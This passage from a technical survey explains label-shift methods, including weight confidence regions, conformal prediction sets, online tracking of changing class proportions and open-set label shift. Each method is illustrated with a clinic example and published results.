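The guaranteed region is much wider than the approximate method's range, which puts w(ill) between about 1.4 and 2.6. It even includes weights of 1 for both classes, which would mean no shift. A direct test on the same data rejects that by about four standard errors, so the direct test is clearly better for a gate. The guaranteed region is so wide because it allows all six shares to be at their least favourable limits together and ignores the constraint that the shares in each population add up to 1. Li and colleagues note that using this constraint could make the region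 smaller, but the region would no longer have a simple linear description.

An earlier method, from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023), gives even wider limits. It starts from the same kind of intervals but solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from another. At each step it calculates the lowest and highest possible results and carries them forward, so one unknown number can have two values in the same calculation. In the clinic, the lower limit for w(ill) uses 11.6% for the share of healthy flagged patients in one place and 6.8% in another. The resulting limits are 0.82 and 4.08, compared with 0.83 and 3.90 from the linear programs. The method also needs a classifier that is fairly accurate on every class, and may otherwise return no limits.

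With two classes, elimination gives only slightly longer intervals than linear programming, but each further elimination step adds to the difference. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the intervals from elimination were typically 1.2 times as long for two classes and about 1,900 times as long for 200 or more. With 500 classes, the linear programs took 1.7 seconds and elimination took 0.3, so speed is little reason to prefer elimination.

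### Prediction sets

Limits on the weights describe the population, but a doctor needs to know how certain the model is about one patient. Conformal prediction expresses this by returning a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any classifier, and a poor one simply produces larger sets. The standard version assumes that source and target have the same distribution, and Podkopaev and Ramdas adapt it to label shift:

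1. Give each held-out source example a score for how badly the model predicted its true label. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of that label.
2. To decide whether label y belongs in a new patient's set, weight the held-out scores by the importance weights of their classes. Add one more score at the maximum, 1, with weight w(y), to represent the new patient.
3. Find the lowest threshold that has at least the desired share of the total weight at or below it.
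4. Include y if its score for the new patient is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the clinic wants 85% coverage. Without weights, the prediction set is "healthy" for every patient. This covers 90% of source patients but only 80% of target patients, and misses everyone who is ill. With the correct weights, coughing patients get the set "ill or healthy" and the others get "healthy". This covers 96% of target patients and misses only the ill patients who don't cough.

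Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, if the weights are correct and label shift holds, the coverage is at least the chosen level for any sample size. With estimated weights, they prove this only in the limit of unlimited estimation data, under a mild technical condition. In the clinic, the sets revert to "healthy" for everyone if the estimated share of ill patients falls below 15%. With 1,000 held-out and 1,000 target patients, this happens about 2% of the time. With 100 of each, it happens about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the coverage is 80% instead of the chosen 85%.

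How much this matters depends on the shift. Li and colleagues found that coverage was clearly too low in one simulation with 100 source and 100 target examples, even though the estimated weights were right on average. On news articles in 24 classes, coverage fell below the intended 90% when almost all the target articles came from one or two classes. In another simulation, with five classes and a moderate shift, estimated weights still gave 89.7% coverage with samples of 50.

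To restore the guarantee, Li and colleagues use the highest threshold that any weights in their confidence region would give. Coverage is then at least the chosen level minus the small probability that the region misses the true weights. In the five-class simulation, this raised coverage to 93.6% with samples of 50, and the average set grew from 1.62 labels to 1.85. With samples of 100,000, the average was 1.64. To save time, they approximated the highest threshold by trying 1,000 random points in the region, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for these sets. Using the separate limits for each weight avoids the approximation but makes the sets slightly larger.

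Si and colleagues aim for a stricter guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), in which coverage must reach the chosen level for almost every dataset the developer might have collected, not just on average. They tested it on five datasets, including chest X-rays and a heart disease survey, with a permitted failure rate of 1 in 2,000. Their sets met the guarantee every time, while sets based on estimated weights without limits did not, even with tens of thousands of examples. A method that achieves exactly 90% on average will fall slightly short on about half of all datasets, so missing the guarantee does not imply a large shortfall in coverage. When the shift was small, their sets were about as large as those of a much cruder conservative method.

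A simpler solution under label shift needs no weights. The developer can set a separate threshold for each class, using only held-out examples of that class, because each class looks the same in source and target. If each class has 85% coverage, the whole population does too, whatever the new class proportions. The guarantee holds for any sample size, and for ill patients as well as for patients overall. In the clinic, coughing patients would get the set "ill" and everyone else "ill or healthy", so 76% of patients would have both labels instead of 24%. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with three overlapping classes, the sets were about as small as weighted ones when there were 350 held-out examples, but larger when there were only 100. With hundreds of classes, few developers would have enough held-out examples of each.

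## Tracking class proportions that keep changing

The methods described so far estimate one set of class proportions from one batch of target data. Most label shift methods assume this setting, according to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026). But the share of patients with flu changes from week to week, and a clinic can't wait for the season to end before correcting its classifier.

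In online label shift, unlabelled inputs arrive in rounds, for example once a week. The class proportions may change from one round to the next, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In each round, the developer must choose a classifier using only the labelled source data and the unlabelled inputs from earlier rounds.

### How much past data to use

Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients a week and wants to estimate the coming week's share of ill patients. An estimate from last week's patients has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Averaging the last w weekly estimates divides the standard error by √w, but the average is (w + 1)/2 weeks out of date. If the share rises by d points a week, the average is too low by d(w + 1)/2 points. The table gives the typical total error (root mean square), in percentage points, when the true share has reached 20%.

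| Data used | Share constant | Rising 0.5 points a week | Rising 1.5 points a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Last 3 weeks | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Last 12 weeks | 0.6 | 3.3 | 9.8 |

Each column has a different best window. If s is the standard error for one week, the squared error is roughly s²/w + (dw/2)², which is smallest when w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3). If the share changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the root-mean-square error doubles. The clinic can't use this formula directly because it doesn't know d.

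### Dynamic regret

To judge a tracking method, we can compare its losses with those of someone who knew more. Let L_t(f) be the expected loss of classifier f in round t, and f_t the classifier that the method chose. Over T rounds,

static regret = Σ L_t(f_t) − min_f Σ L_t(f)

dynamic regret = Σ L_t(f_t) − Σ min_f L_t(f).

Static regret compares the method with the best single classifier for the whole period. Dynamic regret allows the comparator to change every round.

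Suppose the share of ill patients alternates weekly between 5% and 20%. Treating everyone who coughs gives the doctor an error rate of 10.5% in the 5% weeks and 12% in the 20% weeks, while treating nobody gives 5% and 20%. The best single rule is to treat everyone who coughs, with an average error of 11.25%. Using the better rule each week would reduce this to 8.5%. A doctor who always treats coughing patients therefore has no static regret but an average dynamic regret of 2.75 percentage points a week.

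No method can keep dynamic regret low if the proportions jump unpredictably every round. The guarantees therefore depend on the total drift V, the sum of the absolute changes in all class proportions from each round to the next. Each switch between 5% and 20% ill adds 0.3 to V, because the proportions of ill and healthy patients each change by 0.15.

### Averaging the history or following the gradient

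*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that applying BBSE to the prediction for a single unlabelled input gives an unbiased estimate of the current class proportions. In the clinic, a patient with a cough gives an estimate of 129% ill, and one without gives −14%. Neither is a possible proportion, but when 24% of patients cough, the estimates average 20%. Under label shift, a classifier's error rate within each class is fixed, so its total error rate is the sum of these known rates weighted by the class proportions. The estimated proportions therefore give an unbiased estimate of the total error rate without labels for the new inputs.

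The paper proposes two ways of using these estimates to reweight the original classifier. "Follow the history" averages all the estimates so far. Online gradient descent keeps a current set of proportions and moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated loss. The learning rate sets the step size. For both methods, the average static regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The proof for gradient descent assumes that the loss is convex in the proportions, which is only approximately true in the paper's experiments. The result for follow the history requires the original classifier's probabilities to be nearly correct.

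They also tried averaging over a fixed window. In one experiment, 100,000 images from CIFAR-10 arrived one at a time, and the most common class switched between dogs and cats at regular intervals. In another, a classifier sorted 58,437 computer science papers by topic in order of submission, so the drift was real. The table gives the percentage of errors.

| Method | Switch every 100 images | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 | Papers |
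|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 25.6 |
| All history | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 25.6 |
| Last 100 inputs | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| Last 1,000 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Last 10,000 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 25.9 |
| Gradient descent (smoothed loss) | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 25.7 |

For each switching interval, the window of the same length performs worst. Right after a switch, it contains only data from the previous phase, and new data make up half of it only after half a phase. 100 inputs are also far too few to estimate the shares of the papers' 23 topics. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent as the most reliable choice, but on most of these tests it did little better than one fixed correction, as we would expect from a guarantee on static regret.

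### Running several learning rates at once

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, aim for low dynamic regret instead. They update the model's own parameters. In each round, they estimate the proportions with BBSE, weight each class's average source loss by its estimated share, and take a gradient step on the total. Some estimated shares are negative, so the estimated loss may not be convex. But its expected value is convex if the model's loss is convex in its parameters, as in logistic regression, and that is enough for their proof.

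Leaving out constants, the dynamic regret with learning rate η is at most

η·T + 1/η + √(V·T/η).

The model follows noise if the rate is too high and falls behind the drift if it is too low. The best rate is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) unless the drift is tiny. Choosing the rate poses the same problem as choosing the window, because V depends on the true proportions, which nobody observes.

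ATLAS runs several copies of the model, each with twice the learning rate of the one before. It averages the copies' parameters, giving more weight to copies with lower estimated losses so far. It needs only nine copies for 10,000 rounds. Without knowing V, it achieves the same order of regret as the best learning rate would.

In tests on artificial data with 100 inputs per round, ATLAS had an error rate of 4.3% when the proportions switched abruptly at regular intervals, compared with 6.2% for a single learning rate and 6.5% for follow-the-history. With slow, steady drift, follow-the-history did best at 4.7%, compared with 5.4% for ATLAS. A variant of ATLAS can use a guess about the pattern of change. When this variant reused data from earlier cycles, the error rate under regular switching fell to 3.4%.

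### Turning the problem into regression

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, separate the tracking from the classifier. The estimates from each round are noisy measurements of a moving quantity, so any good method for following such a quantity, called online regression, can smooth them. The loss no longer has to be convex in the model's parameters, and the classifier can be anything that outputs probabilities, including a random forest. Each round has four steps:

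1. Ask the regression method for the current class proportions, based on the estimates from earlier rounds.
2. Reweight the original classifier's probabilities with these proportions and predict.
3. Apply soft BBSE to the original, unweighted probabilities for the new inputs. This gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the proportions in this round.
4. Pass the estimate to the regression method.

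The regression mainly uses FLH-FTL, an algorithm that Hazan and Seshadhri published in 2007. It starts a new running average in every round, so it always has averages over windows of every length. It outputs a weighted combination of them. After each new estimate z, it multiplies the weight of each average by e^(−α·error²), where the error is the distance between that average and z, and then rescales the weights. Weight shifts to averages over long windows while the proportions are stable, and to averages over short windows after a jump. With ten classes and 1,000 rounds, the algorithm needs only 40 kilobytes of memory.

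With k classes, the expected dynamic regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

k^(1/6) · T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) + √(k·T) / σ.

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, with each column rescaled to describe one true class. The first term agrees with the clinic's window calculation, where the smallest possible error was proportional to the cube root of the drift per round, V/T. Adding up (V/T)^(1/3) over T rounds gives T^(2/3)·V^(1/3). Baby and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on T and V by more than logarithmic factors.

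If the total drift V stays the same and there are eight times as many rounds, the bound on the average regret per round at least halves. But if the proportions keep moving at the same pace, V grows with T and the bound per round stops shrinking. The comparator is the original classifier reweighted with the true proportions, so if that classifier is miscalibrated, low regret only means doing about as well as a miscalibrated model. Bai and colleagues instead compare their model with the best model of its type in each round.

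The method can be run without knowing V, but it requires label shift to hold in every round, an invertible confusion matrix, and a loss that changes at a limited rate as the proportions change. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the source proportions and the confusion matrix exactly. Baby and colleagues justify this by limiting the number of rounds to the order of √N, where N is the number of labelled examples. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 rounds would require a million labelled examples. The limit makes sense because more unlabelled data can't make up for errors in the matrix.

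Their experiments ran for 1,000 rounds of 10 inputs each and deliberately used little held-out data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of errors when the class proportions switched at random times between two settings. EuroSAT contains satellite images, Fashion contains pictures of clothes, and the papers again have 23 topics.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Fashion | Papers |
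|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| All history | 11 | 10 | 8.5 | 20 |
| Last 100 rounds | 11 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 20 |
| Parameter updates, one learning rate | 14 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| ATLAS | 13 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| FLH-FTL | 10 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 19 |
| True proportions | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

FLH-FTL had the lowest error of any practical method on all four datasets, but it usually beat simple averaging by one point or less. When the proportions rose and fell smoothly, it nearly tied with the two averaging methods. Knowing the true proportions would cut its errors by about half or more, so even a method with the best possible rate leaves a lot of room for improvement with 10 inputs a round.

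The ranking also depends on the amount of held-out data. Updating the parameters with a single learning rate matched FLH-FTL on CIFAR-10 and the papers when there was ten times as much held-out data, and beat it on EuroSAT (7.7% error against 9.4%). Baby and colleagues also ran FLH-FTL with a higher learning rate α than the theorem prescribes, because the prescribed one is often too cautious. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover these results.

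They also consider the easier case in which the true labels arrive after each prediction. The developer can then retrain on all past examples, weighted to match the current proportions. A faster version keeps training the same model on class-balanced samples and reweights its outputs. On CIFAR-10, it took 145 minutes instead of 1,882, with similar accuracy.

### Adaptive learning rates and other recent methods

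ASAP, from Park, Joe and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, replaces ATLAS's copies with one model whose learning rate changes every round. It compares the model's predicted probabilities b_t with those from the previous round and sets

η_t = η_min + (1 − cos(b_{t−1}, b_t)) · (η_max − η_min),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of probabilities are proportional. It then updates the parameters much as Bai and colleagues do. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 77% accuracy, compared with about 60% for ATLAS, in a third of the time.

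ASAP has no regret bound. The proof for ATLAS doesn't apply because it needs gradient estimates that are right on average, and ASAP uses the same inputs to choose the step size and to estimate the gradient, so the product of the two can be biased. The change in predictions between rounds is also an imperfect signal of changing class proportions. If each round contains one patient, the predictions change whenever a coughing patient follows one without a cough, even if the share of ill patients is constant. After a sudden, lasting change in the proportions, the distance between successive rounds is large only once, although the model may need many large steps to adapt.

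The experiments don't settle whether this matters. The shift was extreme, with proportions moving between equal shares and a single class, and some of the competing methods did suspiciously badly. Follow-the-history classified only 19.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under random switching, compared with about 89% in Baby and colleagues' less extreme test. On Tiny ImageNet, two gradient methods have identical average accuracies and standard deviations under all four types of shift, which suggests a mistake.

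Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapt the EM procedure to data streams. Their method updates the proportions after every input, with a step size controlled by a constant c. A large c slows adaptation, and a small c makes the estimates drift from the true proportions. They prove no bound on dynamic regret, and their experiments keep the target proportions fixed during each run, so the results measure how well the method converges but not how well it tracks changes. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning* (2026) also uses EM to follow changing proportions. It reweights CLIP's outputs without training and does not address covariate shift.

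### When the appearance of classes drifts too

All of these methods that invert a confusion matrix measure it on source data, so the matrix goes out of date if the classes' appearance changes. Let C₀ be the matrix from the source, C_t the true matrix in round t, both with columns rescaled as before, and q_t the list of true proportions. The estimate for round t then equals C₀⁻¹·C_t·q_t on average. The tracking method follows this wrong sequence as closely as it would have followed the true proportions.

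Suppose the clinic's autumn dust builds up over ten weeks while the share of patients who are ill stays at 10%. The estimated share climbs smoothly from 10% to 20%, which looks the same as the start of an epidemic. Changing the window or learning rate can't fix this, because the error isn't noise. Methods that update the model's parameters have a further problem, because they train on source examples that no longer look like the target. ASAP may have problems even under pure label shift, because its matrix comes from the initial labelled data while the model changes every round. The matrix goes out of date unless the developer measures it again for the updated model.

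Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, make a weaker assumption, that the inputs of a class may change but some unknown set of their features does not. For example, two MRI machines may produce images of different brightness, while the features that indicate concussion stay the same. To look for such features, they keep training the network on the unlabelled stream, for instance by making it predict how far an image has been rotated. They do this every 100 rounds, after the round's usual label shift update, because this order keeps the gradient estimates unbiased.

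Under pure label shift on CIFAR-10, this lowered the error of FLH-FTL from 12.0% to 7.5% and raised its running time from about one minute to four. It also helped when the target images had added noise, fog or pixelation. But each of these tests used a single type of corruption, and Wu, Datta and colleagues leave to future work the case where the type changes over time. They prove their regret bound only for pure label shift, so when appearance also changes, the new features are not guaranteed to make the confusion matrix valid again.

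## When a new class appears in deployment

All the methods so far assume that every class in the target also occurs in the source. A classifier that knows only "ill" and "healthy" has to give one of those labels to every patient, even one with a disease that was unknown during training. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, give the arrival of COVID-19 as an example.

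In open-set label shift, the k known classes can change in proportion but still look the same, and the target may also contain one new class, numbered k + 1, with no source examples:

p_t(x) = Σⱼ p_t(y = j) · p_s(x|y = j) + p_t(y = k + 1) · p_t(x|y = k + 1),

where the sum runs over the known classes. Everything unfamiliar counts as one class, so two new diseases would be lumped together. The developer wants to estimate all k + 1 shares and to train a classifier that can also answer "new".

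The problem reduces to ordinary label shift when the new class's share is zero, and to learning from positive and unlabelled data (PU learning) when there is only one known class. Researchers have studied PU learning since the late 1990s. In a typical case, medical records that list a certain diagnosis are the positive examples. The remaining records are unlabelled and may include patients with the disease as well as patients without it, in unknown proportions.

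### The same patients, two answers

Suppose some of the clinic's patients now have a rash, which no source patient had. As before, 50% of ill patients have a severe cough, 30% a mild one and 20% none. For healthy patients, the figures are 2%, 8% and 90%. The table gives two explanations for the same 1,000 target patients.

| Sign | Patients | A: ill | A: healthy | A: new disease | B: ill | B: healthy | B: new disease |
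|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cough | 112 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 80 | 15 | 17 |
| Mild cough | 108 | 60 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| No cough or rash | 707 | 40 | 540 | 127 | 32 | 675 | 0 |
| Rash | 73 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 | 160 | 750 | 90 |

In explanation A, 20% of patients have the new disease, and most of them have no visible signs. In explanation B, only 9% have it, and it causes a rash or a severe cough. Ill and healthy patients have their usual signs in both explanations, so open-set label shift holds. BBSE, using only whether patients cough, would estimate that 17% are ill and 83% are healthy, and its output would give no indication of a problem.

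We can get many more explanations from either one by relabeling any share of the ill and healthy patients as having the new disease, because nothing limits what the new disease looks like. The new disease's share could be anything from 9% to 100%. Below 9%, the ill and healthy patients couldn't have their usual mix of signs.

### Conditions that fix the new class's share

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton show that identifying the shares requires a condition they call weak positivity. There must be a set of inputs that the new class never produces, and within that set the known classes' distributions must be linearly independent. To see why, suppose that the new disease sometimes caused every sign. We could then relabel a few of its patients as ill, in the usual proportions of severe, mild and no cough, and still have a valid explanation. (The result assumes that every class has a positive share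 in the target.)

Weak positivity isn't enough, because we still don't know which inputs never occur in the new class. Both explanations in the table satisfy it. In A, the new disease never causes a cough, and in B it always causes a rash or a severe cough. An appendix to *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* has a similar example with five possible inputs, where the new class's share could be 40% or 31%.

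When there are only a few possible inputs, a developer can try every candidate set. In the clinic, three pairs of signs are worth trying. Two give the explanations in the table, and the third is impossible because it would require a negative number of patients with the new disease and a mild cough. Sometimes only one candidate is possible, and the share is then identifiable. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is infeasible for images.

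Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

- **Strong positivity:** every known class has some input that no other class produces, whether known or new.
- **Separability:** the new class never produces an input that occurs in the source, and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent.

Under strong positivity, the share of class j in the target data is the smallest value of p_t(x)/p_s(x|y = j) over all inputs x that class j produces. For example, suppose a blood test is positive in 40% of ill patients and in nobody else. If 12% of target patients test positive, then 12/40 = 30% of target patients are ill. For any other sign, the same division gives at least 30%, because patients from other classes can only add to the numerator. Subtracting the shares of all known classes from 1 gives the share of the new class.

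Under separability, every patient with the new disease would have a rash, so its share would be 7.3%. The table rules out separability, because no mixture of ill and healthy patients gives the remaining 112 severe coughs, 108 mild ones and 707 patients without either sign. As with label shift, data can contradict the assumption but can't prove it. The same is true of strong positivity, because a developer can check on source data that healthy people never test positive, but not that people with an unknown disease never do.

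Once the class shares are known, subtracting the known classes' distributions, each weighted by its share, from the target distribution leaves the new class's distribution multiplied by its own share. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every class for each input.

### Reading a share from the highest scores

The smallest-ratio formula doesn't work directly on X-rays, since hardly any image occurs twice. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, apply it to a classifier's scores instead. Their method, Best Bin Estimation (BBE), uses a classifier trained to distinguish the known class from the unlabelled data. A high score means that an input probably belongs to the known class. For a threshold c, let q_p(c) be the share of known-class examples that score at least c, and q_u(c) the share of unlabelled examples that do. If α is the share of the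 known class in the unlabelled data and q_n(c) is the share of the other examples above the threshold, then

q_u(c) / q_p(c) = α + (1 − α) · q_n(c) / q_p(c).

When only the known class reaches the top scores, q_n(c) is zero and the ratio equals α, as with the blood test. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, or even accurate on most inputs, as long as it gives top scores to some examples of the known class and none of the new class.

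The difficulty is choosing the threshold. A high one gives a pure region with few examples in it, and simply taking the lowest ratio would favour thresholds where chance had made the ratio too low. BBE therefore adds a margin for sampling error to each ratio and picks the threshold with the lowest total. The margin is

(1 + γ)/q_p(c) · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2n_u)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n_p)) ),

for n_p known-class and n_u unlabelled examples, where γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 are typical settings. Here is an example in which the true share is 30%.

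| Known class above threshold | Target above threshold | Ratio | Ratio plus margin, 1,000 of each | Ratio plus margin, 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 117% | 57% |
| 40% | 12% | 30% | 52% | 37% |
| 80% | 31% | 39% | 50% | 42% |

With 10,000 examples of each kind, BBE chooses the second threshold and returns 30%. With 1,000, it chooses the third and returns 39%, because one in ten of the other examples also scores above that threshold.

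Apart from chance, BBE can only overestimate the known class's share, because examples from other classes raise the ratio. If a pure region exists, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and it is smaller when the region holds more of the known class. If no region is pure, some bias remains however much data the developer collects. This bias tends to hide a new class, since overestimating the known class's share means underestimating the share of everything else.

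Elkan and Noto's earlier method (2008), which also uses a classifier, requires that the known class and the others never overlap. Blanchard, Lee and Scott showed in 2010 that the share can be identified under a weaker condition, irreducibility, which requires only that the other examples don't contain a hidden portion of the known class. But an estimator that assumes only irreducibility can converge arbitrarily slowly. BBE remains in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate prevalence.

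### Training without memorising the wrong labels

A large network trained to separate known from unlabelled examples eventually memorises the unlabelled ones, including those that belong to the known class. It then confidently labels these as "other". Conditional Value Ignoring Risk (CVIR), which Garg, Wu and colleagues introduced alongside BBE, removes most of them from training. If 30% of the unlabelled examples belong to the known class, each pass over the data has three steps:

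1. Rank the unlabelled examples by the classifier's current score for the known class.
2. Leave out the 30% with the highest scores.
3. Train the classifier to separate the labelled known examples from the other 70%.

This works because networks tend to learn the real difference between the classes before they memorise individual examples. A better estimate of the share from BBE also helps CVIR leave out the right number of examples, and a better classifier from CVIR gives BBE a purer top region. The full procedure alternates between the two. It starts with a period of ordinary training because the first estimates of the known class's share are often close to 100% and would leave nothing to train on.

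In one test, five CIFAR-10 classes together served as the known class, and the unlabelled images were split evenly between those five and the other five. With a convolutional network, the alternating procedure's estimate of the known class's share was off by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for BBE alone and 19.2 for Elkan and Noto's method. The procedure classified 82.7% of images correctly, while a leading competitor reached 77.2% even though it was given the true share. With a plain fully connected network, however, the alternating procedure was off by 22.5 points and BBE alone by 17.7. Alternating may make the estimate worse if the classifier can't isolate part of the known class.

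### From one known class to many

With k known classes, a developer could run PU learning k times, treating each class in turn as the known one and all others as "other". Subtracting the sum of the k estimated shares from 1 would give the new class's share. This works in theory under strong positivity, but in practice BBE's overestimates add up. With 85 known classes and a new class that makes up 29.8% of the target, an average overestimate of 0.35 percentage points per class would reduce the new class's estimated share to about zero.

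Classification can err in the opposite direction, with most inputs assigned to the new class. An input counts as new only if all k classifiers reject it, so this happens when the classifiers reject too readily. On CIFAR-100, the separate approach estimated the new class's share at about zero, yet its classifiers recognised 99% of the new class's images and only 23% of the images from known classes.

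The method that Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton propose, PULSE, needs only one PU problem for the new class:

1. Split the source and target data into training and held-out parts, and train an ordinary classifier on the k known classes.
2. For each known class, apply BBE to the classifier's held-out scores for that class. Rescale the k estimates so that they add up to 1. They now describe the known classes' proportions relative to each other.
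3. Resample the source data to match these proportions. Under open-set label shift, the target is then a mixture of the resampled source and the new class.
4. Treat the resampled source as a single known class, and alternate between BBE and CVIR. This gives the new class's share and a discriminator d(x), the probability that an input belongs to any of the known classes.
5. Give the new class probability 1 − d(x). Divide d(x) among the known classes according to the original classifier's probabilities, reweighted for the new proportions.

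Suppose two known classes each make up 30% of the target, and BBE overestimates both at 36%. Subtracting these estimates from 100% would put the new class at 28% instead of 40%. Rescaling them to sum to 100% gives each known class 50%, which is its correct share of the known classes, so the error doesn't affect the next steps. Rescaling helps less when BBE overestimates some classes much more than others.

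Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton prove that, if every known class has a pure top region, the total error in the estimates from step 2 is at most of order

√(k³ · log k / n) + √(k² · log k / m)

for n labelled source and m target examples. Leaving logarithms aside, ten times as many classes would need a thousand times as many labelled examples to keep the same bound. For CVIR, they prove convergence to the best classifier only in a simple setting, with a linear classifier, two cleanly separated classes, unlimited data and a known share.

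### Results on seven datasets

They tested PULSE on images, news articles, mouse cells, breast tumours and skin diseases. In each dataset, they merged some randomly chosen classes into one new class and removed them from the source. They also changed the proportions of the known classes. The "discriminator" in the table is a classifier trained to tell source from target without correcting for those changes, and its estimates use Elkan and Noto's formula.

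| Dataset (known classes) | New class's true share | Accuracy: source-only | Separate PU | PULSE | Error in new share, in points: discriminator | Separate PU | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (9) | 21.5% | 67.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 33.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (85) | 29.8% | 46.6% | 36.3% | 63.4% | 4.6 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30, images (24) | 39.4% | 32.0% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 13.5 | 39.4 | 5.4 |
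| Newsgroups, articles (16) | 37.3% | 39.3% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 17.6 | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris, cells (28) | 63.7% | 33.8% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 7.1 | 30.7 | 5.8 |
| BreakHis, tumours (6) | 27.1% | 70.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet, skin (18) | 31.3% | 41.4% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 8.3 | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on every dataset. On four of the seven, the separate approach's error equals the new class's true share, so it estimated that share at zero. The two approaches came closest on BreakHis, which has only six known classes.

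Much of PULSE's gain over the source-only classifier comes from being able to predict the new class, which the source-only classifier can never do. This limits the source-only classifier's score to at most 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on Tabula Muris.

PULSE isn't always the most accurate method, either for estimating the new class's share or for classifying. On CIFAR-100, its estimate of the share was off by 7.8 points and the plain discriminator's by 4.6, although the discriminator classified only 45.8% of images correctly. The discriminator's estimate was also closer when the new class made up 76.9% of the news articles, with an error of 6.4 points against 17.9 for PULSE. When the new class made up 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, PULSE estimated the share better than separate PU learning did, but it classified only 83.7% of images correctly, compared with 89.9% for separate PU learning.

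General-purpose methods for new classes, which make no explicit assumption about how the known classes change, mostly did worse. The best of five reached 70.4% on CIFAR-10. These methods usually call an input new when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, but the right threshold depends on the dataset and on how common the new class is. Using the best threshold raised the result to 75.6%, but a developer cannot find that threshold directly without target labels. PULSE first estimates the new class's share, then uses that estimate to guide the classifier.

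These tests were designed so that label shift held, and most of the new classes were quite distinct from the known ones. In a harder test, the classes were age groups in photographs of faces, with people over 70 as the new class. PULSE still estimated the new class's share to within about 1 percentage point, compared with 11 for the separate approach, but each classified only 57% of the faces correctly.

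### When the known classes change too

Suppose that 40% of source patients with an illness have a positive blood test and the rest have only a fever. Among target patients, 12% test positive and 88% have only a fever. Under open-set label shift, 30% of target patients have the illness and 70% have a new disease that causes fever. But if the effects of the illness can change, everyone who has it could now test positive, with all the fever-only cases coming from a new disease. Or there could be no new disease, and the illness could now cause a positive test less often. In all three cases, only patients with the illness test positive, so a positive test still identifies it, but the share of positive tests is no longer enough to work out how many people have it.

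In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) define background shift as any change in the distribution of the known classes, including changes in what the classes look like. They prove that for every algorithm, there is a problem with background shift on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%, even though the problem satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier. The guarantee for PULSE therefore depends on label shift holding among the known classes.

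Their own method, CoLOR, assumes separability, which means that the new class never looks like a known class and that known classes in the target produce only inputs that also occur in the source, though in any proportions. An input that could not have come from the source must then belong to the new class. CoLOR allows the known classes to change much more than PULSE does, but its assumption about the new class is stricter. In explanation A for the clinic, that assumption would fail because 127 of the 200 patients with the new disease look healthy. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar signs would find only the 73 with a rash.

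A plain discriminator between source and target data can find inputs from a new class given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. With limited data, it may instead learn the difference between the source and target versions of the known classes, especially when the new class is small. CoLOR changes the objective by training a classifier to flag at least a chosen share of the target as new while flagging as little of the source as possible. A known class that has become more common still occurs in the source, so flagging it produces false alarms there.

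The right share of target examples to flag is unknown, so CoLOR trains several detectors at once, each for a different share. The detectors use the same internal features as the classifier for the known classes. On held-out data, CoLOR then picks the detector that flags the most target examples while flagging fewer than 1% of source examples.

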